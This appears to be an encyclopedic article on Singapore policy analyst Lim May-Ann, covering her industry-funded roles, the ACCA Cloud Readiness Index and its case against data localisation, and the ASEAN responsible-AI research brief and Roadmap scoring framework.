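# Lim May-Ann on AI and data governance in ASEAN and the Asia-Pacific

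## Lim May-Ann's career and how her work is attributed

Lim May-Ann, also known as May-Ann Lim, is a technology policy analyst in Singapore. She works on data governance (the rules on who may collect, store, move and use data), cloud computing and artificial intelligence, mostly in Southeast Asia and the wider Asia-Pacific. Since 2011 she has worked for TRPC, a research firm; the Asia Cloud Computing Association (ACCA), the trade association of the region's cloud industry; and Access Partnership, the consultancy that absorbed TRPC in 2021. Her two most notable projects are the Cloud Readiness Index, which ranks economies by how well their infrastructure and rules suit cloud computing, and *Responsible AI in Southeast Asia* (2024), a research brief. She wrote the brief with Jonathan Gonzalez, Peter Lovelock and three other colleagues at Access Partnership, in collaboration with the secretariat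 of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN).

Most of this work is collective. Some is published under Lim's name, some under several names including hers, and much under only the name of an organisation, sometimes one whose members had a financial interest in the conclusions. Readers who want to know Lim's own views have to find out who employed her at the time and who was paying that employer.

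### Posts and dates

Lim's own curriculum vitae, from late 2025, is the most complete record of her appointments. The table follows it except in the last row, which comes from Access Partnership's website.

| Dates | Organisation | Post |
|---|---|---|
| May 2008 – June 2011 | Singapore Institute of International Affairs | Manager for policy research, media and public education |
| November 2011 – May 2021 | TRPC | Research director, then managing director from 2018 |
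| December 2013 – November 2021 | ACCA | Executive director |
| December 2021 onwards | ACCA | Emeritus director |
| 2019 – 2026, in three terms | Singapore Data Protection Appeal Panel | Member |
| June 2021 – December 2023 | Access Partnership | Director of the Fair Tech Institute |
| January – December 2024 | Access Partnership | Director of data governance |
| December 2024 onwards | Access Partnership | Director of multilateral relations, data policy and partnerships |
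| December 2024 onwards | Coalition for Cybersecurity in Asia-Pacific | Executive director |
| 2026 | Access Partnership Institute | Director |

Other sources differ from the CV in places, including on who ran the Fair Tech Institute, a unit set up to advise governments and develop good practice in technology policy. When Access Partnership (2021) announced that it had taken in TRPC, it said TRPC's founder, Peter Lovelock, would lead the institute, but the CV lists Lim as its director from that same month. Lim may have reported to Lovelock, or the plan may have changed.

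The most important discrepancy concerns Lim's role at the ACCA. According to the CV, she moved from executive director to emeritus director at the end of 2021. However, the International Institute of Communications' *Lim May-Ann*, a biography from her time as director of data governance, still lists her as executive director, as does MWC Shanghai's *May-Ann Lim*, a 2026 speaker biography. The CV is more specific and is probably right. Access Partnership's *Asia Cloud Computing Association*, from January 2026, lists the association as on hiatus. An ACCA report can safely be connected with Lim if it dates from December 2013 to November 2021.

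According to the 2026 pages, she now directs the Access Partnership Institute, the consultancy's in-house think tank, which has chosen AI, health and space technology as its subjects for the year. She keeps her title in multilateral relations and data policy, and still runs the Coalition for Cybersecurity in Asia-Pacific (CCAPAC), an industry group. MWC Shanghai also lists her as president of the Internet Society's Singapore chapter and a current member of the Data Protection Appeal Panel, where her third term runs to 2026.

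Unlike Lim's other roles, her panel seat is a public office with a duty to judge cases. She holds it alongside jobs in which companies are the members or the clients. Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission enforces the country's privacy law, and organisations or individuals who dispute its decisions can appeal. Under the statute, as published by Singapore Statutes Online, the panel's chairperson may pick a committee of three or more members to hear an appeal.

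### Data flows, localisation and ASEAN's way of making rules

A cross-border data flow is the movement of data from one country to another for storage, processing or use. For example, if a clinic in Manila keeps its patient records on a server in Singapore, data crosses a border every time the clinic updates a record.

Data localisation is a legal requirement to store or process certain data inside the country. In September 2024, for example, Thailand's cybersecurity agency issued standards for cloud systems. Linklaters' *Enhanced data laws in Southeast Asia* explains that the main data centre for "high impact data" must be in Thailand, but backups may also be kept elsewhere in Southeast Asia or in Hong Kong. The law firm finds the category vaguely defined and suggests that the aim may be partly to protect data and partly to attract foreign investment.

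Data sovereignty is a state's claim to legal authority over data, usually data held in its territory or about its citizens. People often confuse it with localisation, which is one blunt way of enforcing that claim. A government can also enforce it without requiring data to be stored domestically, for instance by setting conditions on transfers abroad and punishing companies that break them. Much of the debate in Lim's field is about whether governments could achieve the aims of localisation by other means.

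Southeast Asian governments try to align their rules through ASEAN, which was founded in 1967. ASEAN (2026) lists eleven member states: Brunei Darussalam, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand, Timor-Leste and Viet Nam. The association works by consensus, so officials negotiate a text until no member objects. It has no parliament to pass region-wide laws, so most regulation stays with the member states.

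This process mainly produces voluntary principles, guides and standards, which lawyers also call soft law. A company faces no legal penalty for ignoring them, although a government may later write parts of them into its own law. The ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics, from February 2024, is one example. Lowy Institute's *Which way ASEAN's AI governance approach* credits the method with flexibility among states that have little in common politically or economically, and with giving the less advanced ones time to catch up. It also notes that the approach has a drawback. Part of the drawback is that companies working in more than one country have to follow each country's approach separately. Singapore, for example, has built its own ethical frameworks and a testing toolkit called AI Verify, while Malaysia has set up a national AI office.

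### Who pays, and what they want

The ACCA, a not-for-profit founded in 2010, is a trade association, a body that companies in one industry join to argue their common case. Members of such associations normally pay dues, and a small staff meets officials, answers government consultations and publishes research. Out-Law News' *Concerns about data sovereignty, data flow and security are holding back cloud* describes the ACCA as a group that lobbies on regulation to promote the use of cloud services. An older membership list in Terrapinn's *Asia Cloud Computing Association* has 23 names, including Microsoft, Cisco, HP, AT&T, Verizon and Equinix.

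The association calls itself vendor-neutral, which means it does not favour Microsoft over Cisco, for example, but not that it is neutral between the cloud industry and its regulators.

The ACCA represents cloud companies, which gain from open data flows. If data can move freely, a provider can serve a dozen countries from a few large data centres. Under a localisation rule, it must build or rent capacity in each country that has one, or give up the customers whose data the rule covers. Some members probably benefit less from open data flows than others. Equinix rents out space in data centres, and the members also include Philippine telecoms companies such as PLDT and Globe. Firms like these could gain business when a government requires local storage. But the association has publicly supported openness. Out-Law News reports that it complained of inconsistent privacy and security laws across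 14 Asian markets and backed a voluntary certification scheme for data transfers run by the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum.

Policy consultancies track regulation and write reports for clients, advise them on what to say to ministries and often arrange the meetings. TRPC, which Lovelock co-founded in 1995, worked for development lenders, international organisations and telecoms and technology companies. Access Partnership's 2021 merger announcement praised it as "a discreet shaper of policy". Access Partnership's *About Us* offers to help companies by shaping how policy and regulation affect their business, and says that the firm works across governments and regional organisations for the most "business-friendly result". The World Economic Forum's *Access Partnership* describes the firm as also helping governments design rules that attract investment. In April 2025 the firm bought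 Asia Group Advisors, gaining more than 40 policy specialists in six Southeast Asian countries, according to Access Partnership (2025).

The associations and the consultancies share staff. Lim ran the ACCA while she was a senior manager at TRPC, and Access Partnership later supplied the ACCA's secretariat, the staff who do its daily work. Access Partnership is also the secretariat of CCAPAC, whose members, according to an undated list, are Amazon Web Services, Becton Dickinson, Cisco, MasterCard and Qualcomm. A report by an industry group and a report by a consultancy can therefore come from the same few people in Singapore, so agreement between the two is weak evidence that anyone independent has checked the claim.

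Access Partnership says that the Access Partnership Institute has editorial independence and that its research is self-funded or openly grant-supported. The same page invites enquiries about commissioned work and lists Lim as the contact. Both statements can be true if commissioned work is kept separate from the institute's own research, but a reader of any given report would still want to know who paid for it.

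Research from these organisations reaches governments in several ways. The most open is the public consultation, in which a regulator publishes a proposal and anyone may reply. Some work is sponsored by donors or international bodies. For example, the US government's aid agency, USAID, collaborated with Access Partnership and the ASEAN Secretariat on the 2024 research brief. A consultancy may also write material for officials to use directly. Access Partnership's *How to build AI skilling initiatives that last* (2026) introduces a toolkit for policymakers on training workers to use AI. Access Partnership made the toolkit with AVPN to support a fund that AVPN launched with Google's charitable arm and the Asian Development Bank.

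According to her MWC Shanghai speaker biography, Lim helped draft the ASEAN ICT Masterplan 2020 and worked on reviews of other ASEAN digital plans. Speakers usually supply their own biographies, and this one doesn't specify how much of the drafting she did. She has also written for Development Asia, the Asian Development Bank's policy site, whose page *Lim May-Ann* lists articles in favour of cloud computing for start-ups and public services.

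Cloud providers' commercial interests affect the choice of research questions more than the accuracy of the findings. An association of cloud providers has little reason to commission a study of what a country gains by keeping data at home. That doesn't make the research wrong, and a cloud company may be right that a localisation rule raises costs and does little for privacy.

### Three grades of attribution

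Texts and quotations under Lim's own name are the closest evidence of her own views. An undated article by John Andrews, originally published by Lifehacker Australia, quotes her from her years at the ACCA. According to the article, the association had moved from concentrating on data sovereignty to the wider subject of data governance. "It's about cross-border data flows," Lim says, and asks how one might "lubricate" them. She also describes a project to tag individual fields of data, so that one field could be marked as barred from leaving the country and another as subject to the rules of a particular jurisdiction. This is more accommodating than a plain demand for open borders, because it allows for some data staying in the country and aims to keep that restriction from spreading to the rest. However, Lim was speaking as the executive director of a trade association, and people in that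 position don't usually disagree with their members in public.

A team report that names Lim is weaker evidence of her own views. The acknowledgements of *Responsible AI in Southeast Asia* credit the contents to six people at Access Partnership: Jonathan Gonzalez, Abhineet Kaul, Sarah Lee, May-Ann Lim, Peter Lovelock and Li Xing. Five people from USAID and two from the development contractor DAI gave what the acknowledgements call guiding support during the 18-month project. The six names are listed alphabetically, with no indication of who wrote which chapter, so readers can't tell whether Lim wrote a given recommendation, argued against it or had no part in drafting it. It is fair to say that she put her name to the report, but attributing a particular argument in it to her would be a guess.

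The many unsigned reports and submissions from organisations Lim worked for are the weakest evidence of her views. One example is the Asia Cloud Computing Association's *Response to TRAI's Consultation Paper on Cloud Services* (2019), a submission to India's telecoms regulator. The regulator had recommended requiring cloud providers above a certain size to join a registered industry body and accept its code of conduct. India's telecoms department could give that body directions and cancel its registration if it disobeyed. The association replied that existing Indian laws already covered cloud providers and that further fees and compliance requirements would raise costs for Indian customers. It accepted some regulation, in the form of high-level requirements that state the outcome a government wants. Companies would show that they met these through voluntary industry-written standards, mostly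 by declaring their own compliance, and membership of any industry body would stay optional.

That is close to the soft-law approach that ASEAN later took to AI, but the submission states the ACCA's position and not necessarily Lim's own. She was presumably answerable for it as executive director in December 2019. However, the comments carry no author's name, every recommendation is the association's, and the ACCA existed to represent the kind of companies that would have paid the fees. A position from a document like this is safer to attribute to Lim when she repeats it elsewhere in her own words, as she does with cross-border data flows in the interview.

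## The Cloud Readiness Index and the case against data localisation

In 2011, before Lim became its executive director, the ACCA launched the Cloud Readiness Index, which covers 14 Asia-Pacific economies. It published four more editions while she ran the association, in 2014, 2016, 2018 and 2020. The last two have no named author.

The ACCA also campaigned against data localisation in these years, but localisation rules have almost no effect on countries' scores in its index.

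### How the index works

The Asia Cloud Computing Association (ACCA) scores each economy out of ten on ten equally weighted parameters, for a total out of 100. Press freedom therefore counts as much as broadband speed. Most of the data come from other organisations' indices. The table shows the sources for the *Cloud Readiness Index 2018* (2018) and the *Cloud Readiness Index 2020* (2020), with Indonesia's scores as an example.

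| Parameter | Source in 2018 | Source in 2020 | Indonesia 2018 | Indonesia 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International connectivity | World Economic Forum | International Telecommunication Union (ITU) | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Broadband quality | Akamai | Speedtest | 5.5 | 3.9 |
| Power grid, green policy and sustainability | World Energy Council | Same | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Data centre risk | ACCA, using Cushman & Wakefield's method | TRPC | 3.8 | 5.8 |
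| Cybersecurity | ITU | Same | 4.2 | 7.8 |
| Privacy | ACCA, using the Business Software Alliance's method | TRPC | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| Government regulatory environment | World Economic Forum | World Intellectual Property Organization | 5.6 | 5.9 |
| Intellectual property protection | World Economic Forum | Same | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Business sophistication | World Bank | Same | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Freedom of information | Reporters Without Borders | Same | 6.0 | 6.3 |
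| **Total (from unrounded scores)** | | | **49.4** | **55.0** |

Converting most of these figures to a ten-point scale is simple arithmetic. Internet speeds have no natural maximum, so the ACCA takes the logarithm of each value and applies this formula:

score = 10 × (value − minimum) ÷ (maximum − minimum)

The logarithm shrinks large gaps. In 2018 Singapore's average peak speed was more than four times China's, but its broadband score was just under double (9.5 against 4.9). Where an economy has no data, the ACCA uses the average for economies at a similar income level.

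Indonesia scored 49.4 points in 2018 and ranked 11th. International bandwidth and power supply lowered its score, while business conditions and privacy were its strongest areas. By 2020 it had gained more than five points but fallen to 12th, because India had gained more than nine. Most of Indonesia's gain came from cybersecurity, where the ITU assesses laws, standards and national strategies. The national cyber agency Indonesia set up in 2017 probably helped.

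### Results from 2016 to 2020

| Economy | 2016 rank | 2018 rank | 2018 score | 2020 rank | 2020 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 1 | 2 | 74.1 | 1 | 81.9 |
| Singapore | 2 | 1 | 76.6 | 2 | 81.5 |
| New Zealand | 3 | 3 | 71.1 | 3 | 77.1 |
| Taiwan | 6 | 5 | 66.9 | 4 | 75.2 |
| South Korea | 7 | 7 | 64.8 | 5 | 72.7 |
| Japan | 5 | 4 | 67.1 | 6 | 71.3 |
| Australia | 4 | 6 | 66.3 | 7 | 71.0 |
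| Malaysia | 8 | 8 | 61.0 | 8 | 68.5 |
| Thailand | 10 | 10 | 50.6 | 9 | 60.2 |
| India | 12 | 12 | 47.4 | 10 | 56.7 |
| Philippines | 9 | 9 | 53.6 | 11 | 55.3 |
| Indonesia | 11 | 11 | 49.4 | 12 | 55.0 |
| China | 13 | 13 | 43.1 | 13 | 51.5 |
| Vietnam | 14 | 14 | 41.0 | 14 | 46.2 |

The rankings barely changed. Hong Kong, Singapore and New Zealand held the top three places in all three editions, and China and Vietnam held the bottom two. In 2018 the ACCA worried that the gap between rich and emerging economies had become entrenched. It recommended "Cloud First" policies, under which government departments consider cloud services before buying their own equipment.

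In 2020 the ACCA reported that cloud readiness had advanced in all 14 economies. The average score rose from 59.5 to 66.0, but about 4.6 of those 6.5 points came from data centre risk and the government regulatory environment, and the ACCA had switched to a new source for both. The economies may have improved, or the new sources may just give higher scores. The ACCA explains in the same edition that the index is meant to compare economies with each other and not to track absolute scores, which is the safer way to read it.

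Small differences in rank don't mean much either. Hong Kong beat Singapore by 0.4 points in 2020, but two of Hong Kong's ten scores (cybersecurity and government regulatory environment) were averages of five other economies' scores, including Singapore's.

The 2020 edition was also less independent than earlier ones, because two of its ten parameters came from indices by TRPC, Lim's other employer at the time.

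### The proposal to measure impact

China ranked near the bottom of the Cloud Readiness Index even though Chinese companies were among the world's leaders in mobile payments and other cloud-based services. The ACCA acknowledged this mismatch in 2018, attributing it to a lack of comparable public data about how much people and companies use the cloud. It proposed a new "Cloud Impact" segment. Possible measures included the number of locally developed apps, the growth of financial technology and the industrial use of connected devices.

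The ACCA then tried the idea with three existing indices, on mobile connectivity, innovation and the use of financial technology. China rose from 13th to 10th and Taiwan from 5th to 3rd, while Japan fell from 4th to 7th. The association took the rises as a sign that cloud technology was having a large economic impact in those places despite their structural weaknesses.

Gaps in the data explain much of this. Seven economies had no figure for financial technology, and the published totals only add up if the ACCA counted six of those gaps as zeros. The seventh economy, Taiwan, had no data on any of the three measures and kept its old score, while most other economies' scores fell. If each economy's total is divided by the points it could have earned, China rises one place, to 12th, and Indonesia stays 11th instead of dropping to 13th.

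None of the three indices measures cloud use directly, and the ACCA called the exercise incomplete. The underlying point is still sound, because a country can have fast networks and clear laws but make little use of them. The 2020 edition went back to the original ten parameters.

### What a localisation rule does to a country's score

In 2018 only one question in the index dealt directly with data leaving a country. The question, part of the privacy parameter, was whether companies could transfer data abroad without registering. It was worth at most 1.5 of the index's 100 points, and all 14 economies scored either 1.0 or 1.5.

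Indonesia got 1.0, although it required operators of public services to keep their data centres in the country. Singapore and the Philippines also got 1.0, although the Philippines had no explicit restrictions on data flows, according to the Asia Cloud Computing Association's *Cross-Border Data Flows* (2018). India got the full 1.5, although the same report lists six Indian restrictions and a proposed seventh. If Indonesia had scrapped its rules and earned full marks, its total would have risen to 49.9, but it would have stayed 11th, as it would have with a zero.

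Localisation could in principle lower a country's other scores. The ACCA wrote that Indonesia had fallen on business sophistication and freedom of information "in response to new regulations", but its table shows Indonesia rising on freedom of information, from joint ninth to seventh. Those scores come from the World Bank's survey of business procedures and a press freedom index, and neither covers where companies store data.

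The privacy score changed in 2020, when the ACCA adopted TRPC's Data Protection Index, which has 12 questions based on ASEAN's 2016 data protection framework. TRPC counts promoting the free flow of data across borders as a mark of good policy, so the score favours one side of the data localisation debate. A government that restricts transfers because it distrusts foreign safeguards could lose privacy points.

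Even then, the effect on the ranking was small. If the 12 questions count equally, as the published scores suggest, each is worth about 0.8 of the 100 points. The ACCA named seven economies where governments had proposed, considered or enacted localisation measures in 2018 and 2019: China, Hong Kong, India, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam. Three rose in the 2020 ranking, three kept the same rank and Indonesia fell. The Philippines, which was not on the list, dropped two places. A country's rank therefore tells us very little about whether it lets data move freely, and the index can't show that localisation holds countries back.

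### The argument against localisation

The ACCA made that case in *Cross-Border Data Flows*, which covers India, Indonesia, Japan, the Philippines and Vietnam. Its argument has three main steps.

First, localisation raises costs. A company that must keep data in the country can't shop around for the cheapest or best cloud service, and may lose access to tools that providers run only from abroad. Second, localisation hurts small firms most. A bank can build a second data centre or hire lawyers to find a way round the rule, but a start-up usually can't, and it depends more on cheap rented computing power. Third, local storage is not necessarily safer. The ACCA argues that domestic companies, especially small ones, have fewer resources for dealing with modern cyberattacks, though governments often assume that data kept at home is better protected.

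The first step is the best supported, though the size of the cost is uncertain. For India, the ACCA cites an estimate by the European Centre for International Political Economy, a think tank, that localisation requirements would lower GDP by 0.1%, or by 0.8% if they covered the whole economy. A study by Chatham House and the Centre for International Governance Innovation estimated the loss from India's restrictive data rules at 0.25% a year. The ACCA's summary of the India chapter gives a range of 0.7% to 1.7%, and the upper figure is more than double any estimate in the chapter. For Indonesia, the ACCA cites a loss of 0.5% of GDP. It writes that companies in many countries considering localisation would pay 30–60% more for computing, but doesn't give a separate figure for Indonesia.

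The second step is plausible, but the ACCA supports it mainly with company profiles. The third mixes up the location of a server with the competence of whoever runs it. If a large foreign provider builds a data centre in Jakarta, the data is in Indonesia and the provider's security staff still look after it. Localisation makes data less safe mainly where no such provider is willing to build.

### Indonesia and Tokopedia

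Indonesia is the ACCA's clearest example of a government working against its own plans. It wanted Southeast Asia's largest digital economy by 2020, with USD 130 billion in online sales. But Government Regulation 82 of 2012 (GR82) required operators of electronic systems for public services to have a data centre and a disaster recovery centre in the country. A 2016 regulation extended similar requirements to personal data, and the financial regulator had separate rules for banks and insurers.

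The ACCA illustrated the stakes with a profile of Tokopedia, an online marketplace where about two million people and businesses had shops by 2017. Tokopedia rented cloud capacity to cope with surges in traffic. It also used software from Nutanix to cut its servers from 25 to two, and hired a firm based in New York and India to target its advertising. The ACCA concluded that localisation "would have curbed Tokopedia's growth".

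The example doesn't show that. Tokopedia grew into one of Indonesia's most valuable start-ups while GR82 was law, although the data centre requirement only took full effect in October 2017. The saving from Nutanix came from running several systems on one piece of hardware, which works just as well on a server in Jakarta. The advertising contract is better evidence, because it relied on a foreign company analysing Indonesian customers' behaviour.

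The ACCA also sometimes treats a measure as a data restriction when it might reduce online trade but is not a rule about data. It describes a proposed Indonesian tax on e-commerce as a data restriction, and treats Japan's requirement that doctors hold a Japanese licence as an indirect barrier to data flows.

The ACCA's alternative to GR82 is more persuasive than its example. The association favoured the kind of three-class scheme that Indonesia's communications minister, Rudiantara, suggested in October 2017. Strategic data, such as military and intelligence records, would have to stay in Indonesia. Important data could go abroad if the owner or the cloud provider guaranteed the government access for law enforcement. All other data could move freely. This classification resembles the tagging of individual data fields that Lim described in her interview about the association's work.

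More broadly, the ACCA advises ministries to agree on a single position on data flows, and regulators to act as "referees" and not "police". It cites an Indonesian proposal to regulate internet services as an example of what happens when ministries don't coordinate. The proposal limited access to mobile services for newborn care and to Khan Academy's free lessons, and neither the health ministry nor the education ministry had known that it would.

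The report's opening pages credit the association and no individual author. Joshua Meltzer of the Brookings Institution and Peter Lovelock of TRPC wrote a companion study, *Regulating for a Digital Economy* (2018). Lim's signed work from this period deals more with the benefits of the cloud than with localisation. In 2021 she wrote two Asian Development Bank working papers on cloud computing with Thomas Abell and Arndt Husar, one on digital government and the other on technology start-ups.

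### The USD 1.2 trillion figure

The ACCA opens *Cross-Border Data Flows* by writing that India's GDP could be USD 1.2 trillion higher if the country had sped up its participation in "all types of global data flows".

The India chapter traces the figure to the McKinsey Global Institute's Connectedness Index and words it differently. It says India's GDP would have been USD 1.2 trillion (58%) higher if the country had spent the previous ten years catching up with leading countries in all types of global flows, which include goods, services, money and people as well as data. By using the word "data", the opening sentence presents an estimate about globalisation in general as one about the internet.

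The 58% gain also doesn't measure the cost of localisation. It is about 70 times the 0.8% loss that the ACCA cites for a localisation rule covering India's whole economy. The 0.8% figure is much more relevant to a government deciding whether to pass such a rule.

### Why governments localise data

The ACCA concedes that some of the reasons for localisation "appear reasonable", such as law enforcement. If the police need records that a company keeps abroad, they may have to ask another country's authorities, who may be slow to respond or may refuse. Rudiantara's middle class of data depends on solving this problem. A provider can promise the Indonesian government access, but the law where the server is located may forbid it.

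Regulators also find it easier to enforce privacy law against a company with staff and equipment in the country. Some governments hope that localisation will attract investment in data centres. The ACCA's estimates cover the costs of localisation, but a full assessment would also count any benefits from investment and enforcement.

The strength of the case against a data localisation rule depends largely on whether the rule requires the only copy of the data to stay in the country or just a copy. India's 2014 accounting rules let companies keep their financial records abroad as long as they store a backup in India. This adds some expense, but companies can still use any cloud service and Indian officials can still inspect the books. The ACCA lists this requirement alongside much stricter ones. A ban on sending data abroad does far more damage to a cloud business, so the case against it is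 stronger.

Government access to data can also be a problem. A Vietnamese decree from 2013 required internet companies to keep at least one server in the country so that state agencies could inspect and obtain information on request. Police can use such a server to investigate fraud, but they can also use it to find a government critic. For some users, foreign storage is safer because their own government can't easily reach it.

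### How the rules have changed since 2018

Indonesia moved towards the ACCA's position. Government Regulation 71 of 2019 replaced GR82 and lets most private companies store data abroad if Indonesian authorities can access it. Public bodies must still keep their data in the country unless the technology they need isn't available there, and financial regulators have kept their own rules. The Personal Data Protection Law of 2022 allows transfers abroad if the destination country has equivalent protection, binding safeguards are in place, or the person consents.

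India tightened its rules on data transfers before it loosened them. In April 2018 its central bank ordered payment companies to store their transaction data only in India. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 permits transfers to any country that the government hasn't restricted. The detailed rules, issued in November 2025 and taking effect in stages over 18 months, let the government require the largest handlers of data to keep certain kinds in India.

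Japan and the Philippines still set conditions for transferring data abroad rather than requiring it to be stored locally. Japan allows transfers if the receiving country or company offers comparable protection, or if the person concerned consents. In the Philippines, a company that sends personal data abroad remains responsible for it.

In early 2018 the ACCA noted that the latest draft of Vietnam's cybersecurity law no longer required local servers, but the law passed that June included a localisation requirement. A 2022 decree applied the requirement to all domestic companies that handle certain user data, and to foreign ones in some circumstances. Under a separate personal data law, in force since January 2026, companies that transfer personal data abroad generally have to file an impact assessment with the authorities within 60 days of the first transfer.

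## The responsible AI research brief and the ASEAN Roadmap

ASEAN began to write regional guidance on AI while its member states were rewriting their data rules. Its digital ministers had promised this guidance in 2021, and the ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics, which is mostly for companies, came out in February 2024. In the same month, Access Partnership published the research brief that names Lim. The brief was groundwork for a second ASEAN document, the Responsible AI Roadmap, which is for governments.

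### The ASEAN Guide and its expansion

The Guide has seven principles: transparency and explainability, fairness and equity, security and safety, robustness and reliability, human-centricity, privacy and data governance, and accountability and integrity. In *AI Safety Governance, the Southeast Asian Way*, a report for the Brookings Institution and the non-profit AI Safety Asia, Chua, Tham and Okolo (2025) trace these principles to UN and national frameworks.

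Companies also get a template for assessing the risks of an AI system. For example, a bank that wants to screen loan applications with software could use the template to check whether the software treats some applicants unfairly before relying on its results. Governments get national and regional recommendations. The most notable was to form a Working Group on AI Governance to coordinate policy across the region. ASEAN set up the group in 2024, with Singapore in the lead.

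The 2024 Guide covers what ASEAN calls traditional AI, systems trained for a specific task such as classification or prediction. The bank's loan software would count, but a chatbot that writes replies to customers would not, because it is generative AI. ASEAN published an expansion for generative systems in January 2025. According to Chua and colleagues, the expansion focuses on six risks, including misinformation, privacy breaches and deepfakes. It also recommends policy actions to support responsible use, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *RT AI Toolkit*. Both documents are voluntary, and the OECD's *Transitioning ASEAN towards the AI era* notes that countries can adapt the Guide to their readiness for AI.

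### Who made the research brief, and how

The brief and the Roadmap are two parts of one project. According to a disclaimer in the Roadmap, USAID requested and funded the document through Digital Frontiers, a project run by the contractor DAI, and DAI is responsible for its contents. USAID presumably also paid for the brief.

For *Responsible AI in Southeast Asia*, the Access Partnership team reviewed the literature, compared existing ways of assessing countries, and consulted researchers, companies, non-governmental organisations and officials. This work is good evidence of what informed people in the region saw as obstacles in 2023, but weaker evidence of how AI systems affected their users, because policy experts may know little about that.

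The team defined AI broadly, as data-driven algorithmic systems that can "reason, learn, and act". It defined responsible AI as AI developed in a "fair, ethical, safe, trustworthy, and unbiased manner" and used in a transparent, reliable, accountable and inclusive way, following recognised standards. These adjectives all describe how people build and run a system. Neither the definition nor the scoring method the team built on it limits how much harm the system may do.

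### What the brief found

Six of the 11 economies in the study had a national AI plan, policy or strategy. Chua and colleagues also counted six in mid-2025: Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam. ASEAN's *Digital Outlook* (2026) uses data from before October 2025 and also lists strategies for Brunei and Laos, which would make eight. However, its table mixes finished policies with plans and training programmes, so those two strategies may be incomplete.

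AI strategies often produced few results. The team found government bodies duplicating or contradicting each other's work, and confusion about the AI agencies' roles. It also acknowledged that most of the strategies dated from 2021 and may simply have been too new to show results.

Responsible AI also ranked below attracting venture capital. Governments and companies mostly saw AI as a way to cut costs and raise productivity. The team replied that responsible AI is compatible with growth, which is easy to accept, but it also recommended promoting responsible AI as a "gateway to economic growth". This stronger claim is harder to accept, because checking a system for bias costs money now, while the benefits may come later or go to someone else. If responsible AI clearly paid for itself, investors would probably already be asking for it.

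The team thought the most important obstacle was the gap between countries. Connectivity, digital skills and access to education differ widely between and within them, so a policy that suits Singapore may be useless in rural Laos.

### How the benchmarking framework works

To address these differences, the team developed a framework of 40 criteria, ten in each of four pillars. Governments can use it to find out what they lack. The Roadmap keeps the criteria and the descriptions of the pillars, under new names.

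| Pillar in the Roadmap | What it covers | One of its ten questions |
|---|---|---|
| Internal governance structures and measures | National AI laws, policies and agencies | Is there a national body to coordinate AI policy? |
| Human centricity and involvement | Principles, guidelines and standards | Do businesses have any responsible AI guidelines? |
| Risks and operations management | Skills, education and the business environment | Do universities teach AI, and responsible AI in particular? |
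| Stakeholder interaction and communication | Companies, academics and civil society groups that help reduce harm | Is there an AI industry association? |

The new names closely follow the four parts of the ASEAN Guide's advice to companies, and they don't always fit. The description of "Risks and operations management" covers only skills and investment, although several of the questions under that heading deal with risk.

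Countries fall into three levels of maturity. An emerging country lacks basics such as a national strategy. A promising one has a strategy and an agency but struggles to coordinate them, and may be short of talent and investment. An advanced one has mature rules and keeps them up to date.

The Roadmap's annex explains how to score a country. A "yes" earns 3 points and a "no" earns 0. An answer in between earns 1.5, usually because the government has announced something but not done it, or because the evidence is inconclusive. A country gets a separate score out of 30 for each pillar, where 0–10 is emerging, 11–20 is promising and 21–30 is advanced.

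Here is how an imaginary country might score on the first pillar if it had announced an AI strategy and an AI agency but had not yet delivered either.

| Question | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Is there a national AI policy or strategy? | Announced | 1.5 |
| 2. Does it have clear objectives, milestones and responsibilities? | No | 0 |
| 3. Is there a national body to coordinate AI? | Announced | 1.5 |
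| 4. Does that body have a clear mandate and a budget? | No | 0 |
| 5. Does it keep AI companies informed about policy? | No | 0 |
| 6. Do any data or privacy laws contradict efforts to enable AI? | No | 3 |
| 7. Does the policy refer to a positive impact on society? | Inconclusive | 1.5 |
| 8. Does it contain measures to enable responsible AI? | Upcoming | 1.5 |
| 9. Does the national body have responsible AI measures? | No | 0 |
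| 10. Is responsible AI one of its priorities? | No | 0 |
| **Total** | **Emerging** | **9** |

At this level, the Roadmap's two governance actions are to develop a national AI strategy and to name a body to coordinate AI initiatives. If the country did both and nothing else changed, it would score 12 and reach the "promising" level. Its next action would be to give the new body the power to coordinate work across government.

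If it published the strategy first, it would have 10.5 points, because scores go up in steps of 1.5. It would then have no level, since emerging stops at 10 and promising starts at 11.

### From the brief to the Roadmap

The brief ended with ten general recommendations and a further set for each level of maturity. The Roadmap turns these into 15 actions for ASEAN as a region and 23 for national governments. It sorts the national actions by maturity level, and the table lists them in shortened form.

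| Level | Governance | Skills | Risk | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Write a strategy; name an agency | Teach basic digital and AI skills | Enforce privacy law; start monitoring risks | Keep a regional collection of AI use cases |
| Promising | Empower the agency | Spread AI among businesses; teach data skills | Strengthen data protection; promote risk tools; set up a supervised test environment | Raise public awareness of risks and benefits |
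| Advanced | Update AI rules; share data between agencies | Protect at-risk groups; design for accessibility; train officials and specialists | Strengthen cybersecurity; develop privacy-enhancing technology | Support start-ups; share knowledge |

Where possible, the regional actions come with objectives, milestones and measures of progress. For AI skills, for example, ASEAN would first identify the skills the workforce needs, then run courses across the region and later expand them. It would count enrolments, certificates and graduates who find AI jobs within six months. The dates are indicative, and governments may adapt or ignore them.

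After workshops with people from across the region, the project team picked eight priorities from the regional list. Four would help Southeast Asia build and use more AI: training officials, supporting start-ups, improving digital infrastructure and creating secure platforms for sharing data. The other four are about consultation and cooperation: involving communities, discussing AI governance with companies and civil society, running more cross-border projects and taking part in global forums. The team did not pick the only regional action with AI risks in its title, a plan to raise awareness of them. The brief had criticised governments for putting growth ahead of responsibility, and the workshop participants seem to have had similar preferences to those governments.

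Lim is one of the brief's six named authors, but the Roadmap has no list of authors, so her part in it is unclear. The Roadmap reuses the brief's framework and several of its passages, and credits its tables and diagrams to Access Partnership. Lim may well have worked on it, as she was then the firm's director of data governance.

### What a readiness score measures

A readiness score mostly shows whether a country has certain policies, institutions and skills. None of the 40 questions is about how many people AI systems have harmed, or how badly. The closest is the last question, on whether anyone regularly monitors AI systems and their effects on people, and a "yes" earns full marks whatever the monitoring finds.

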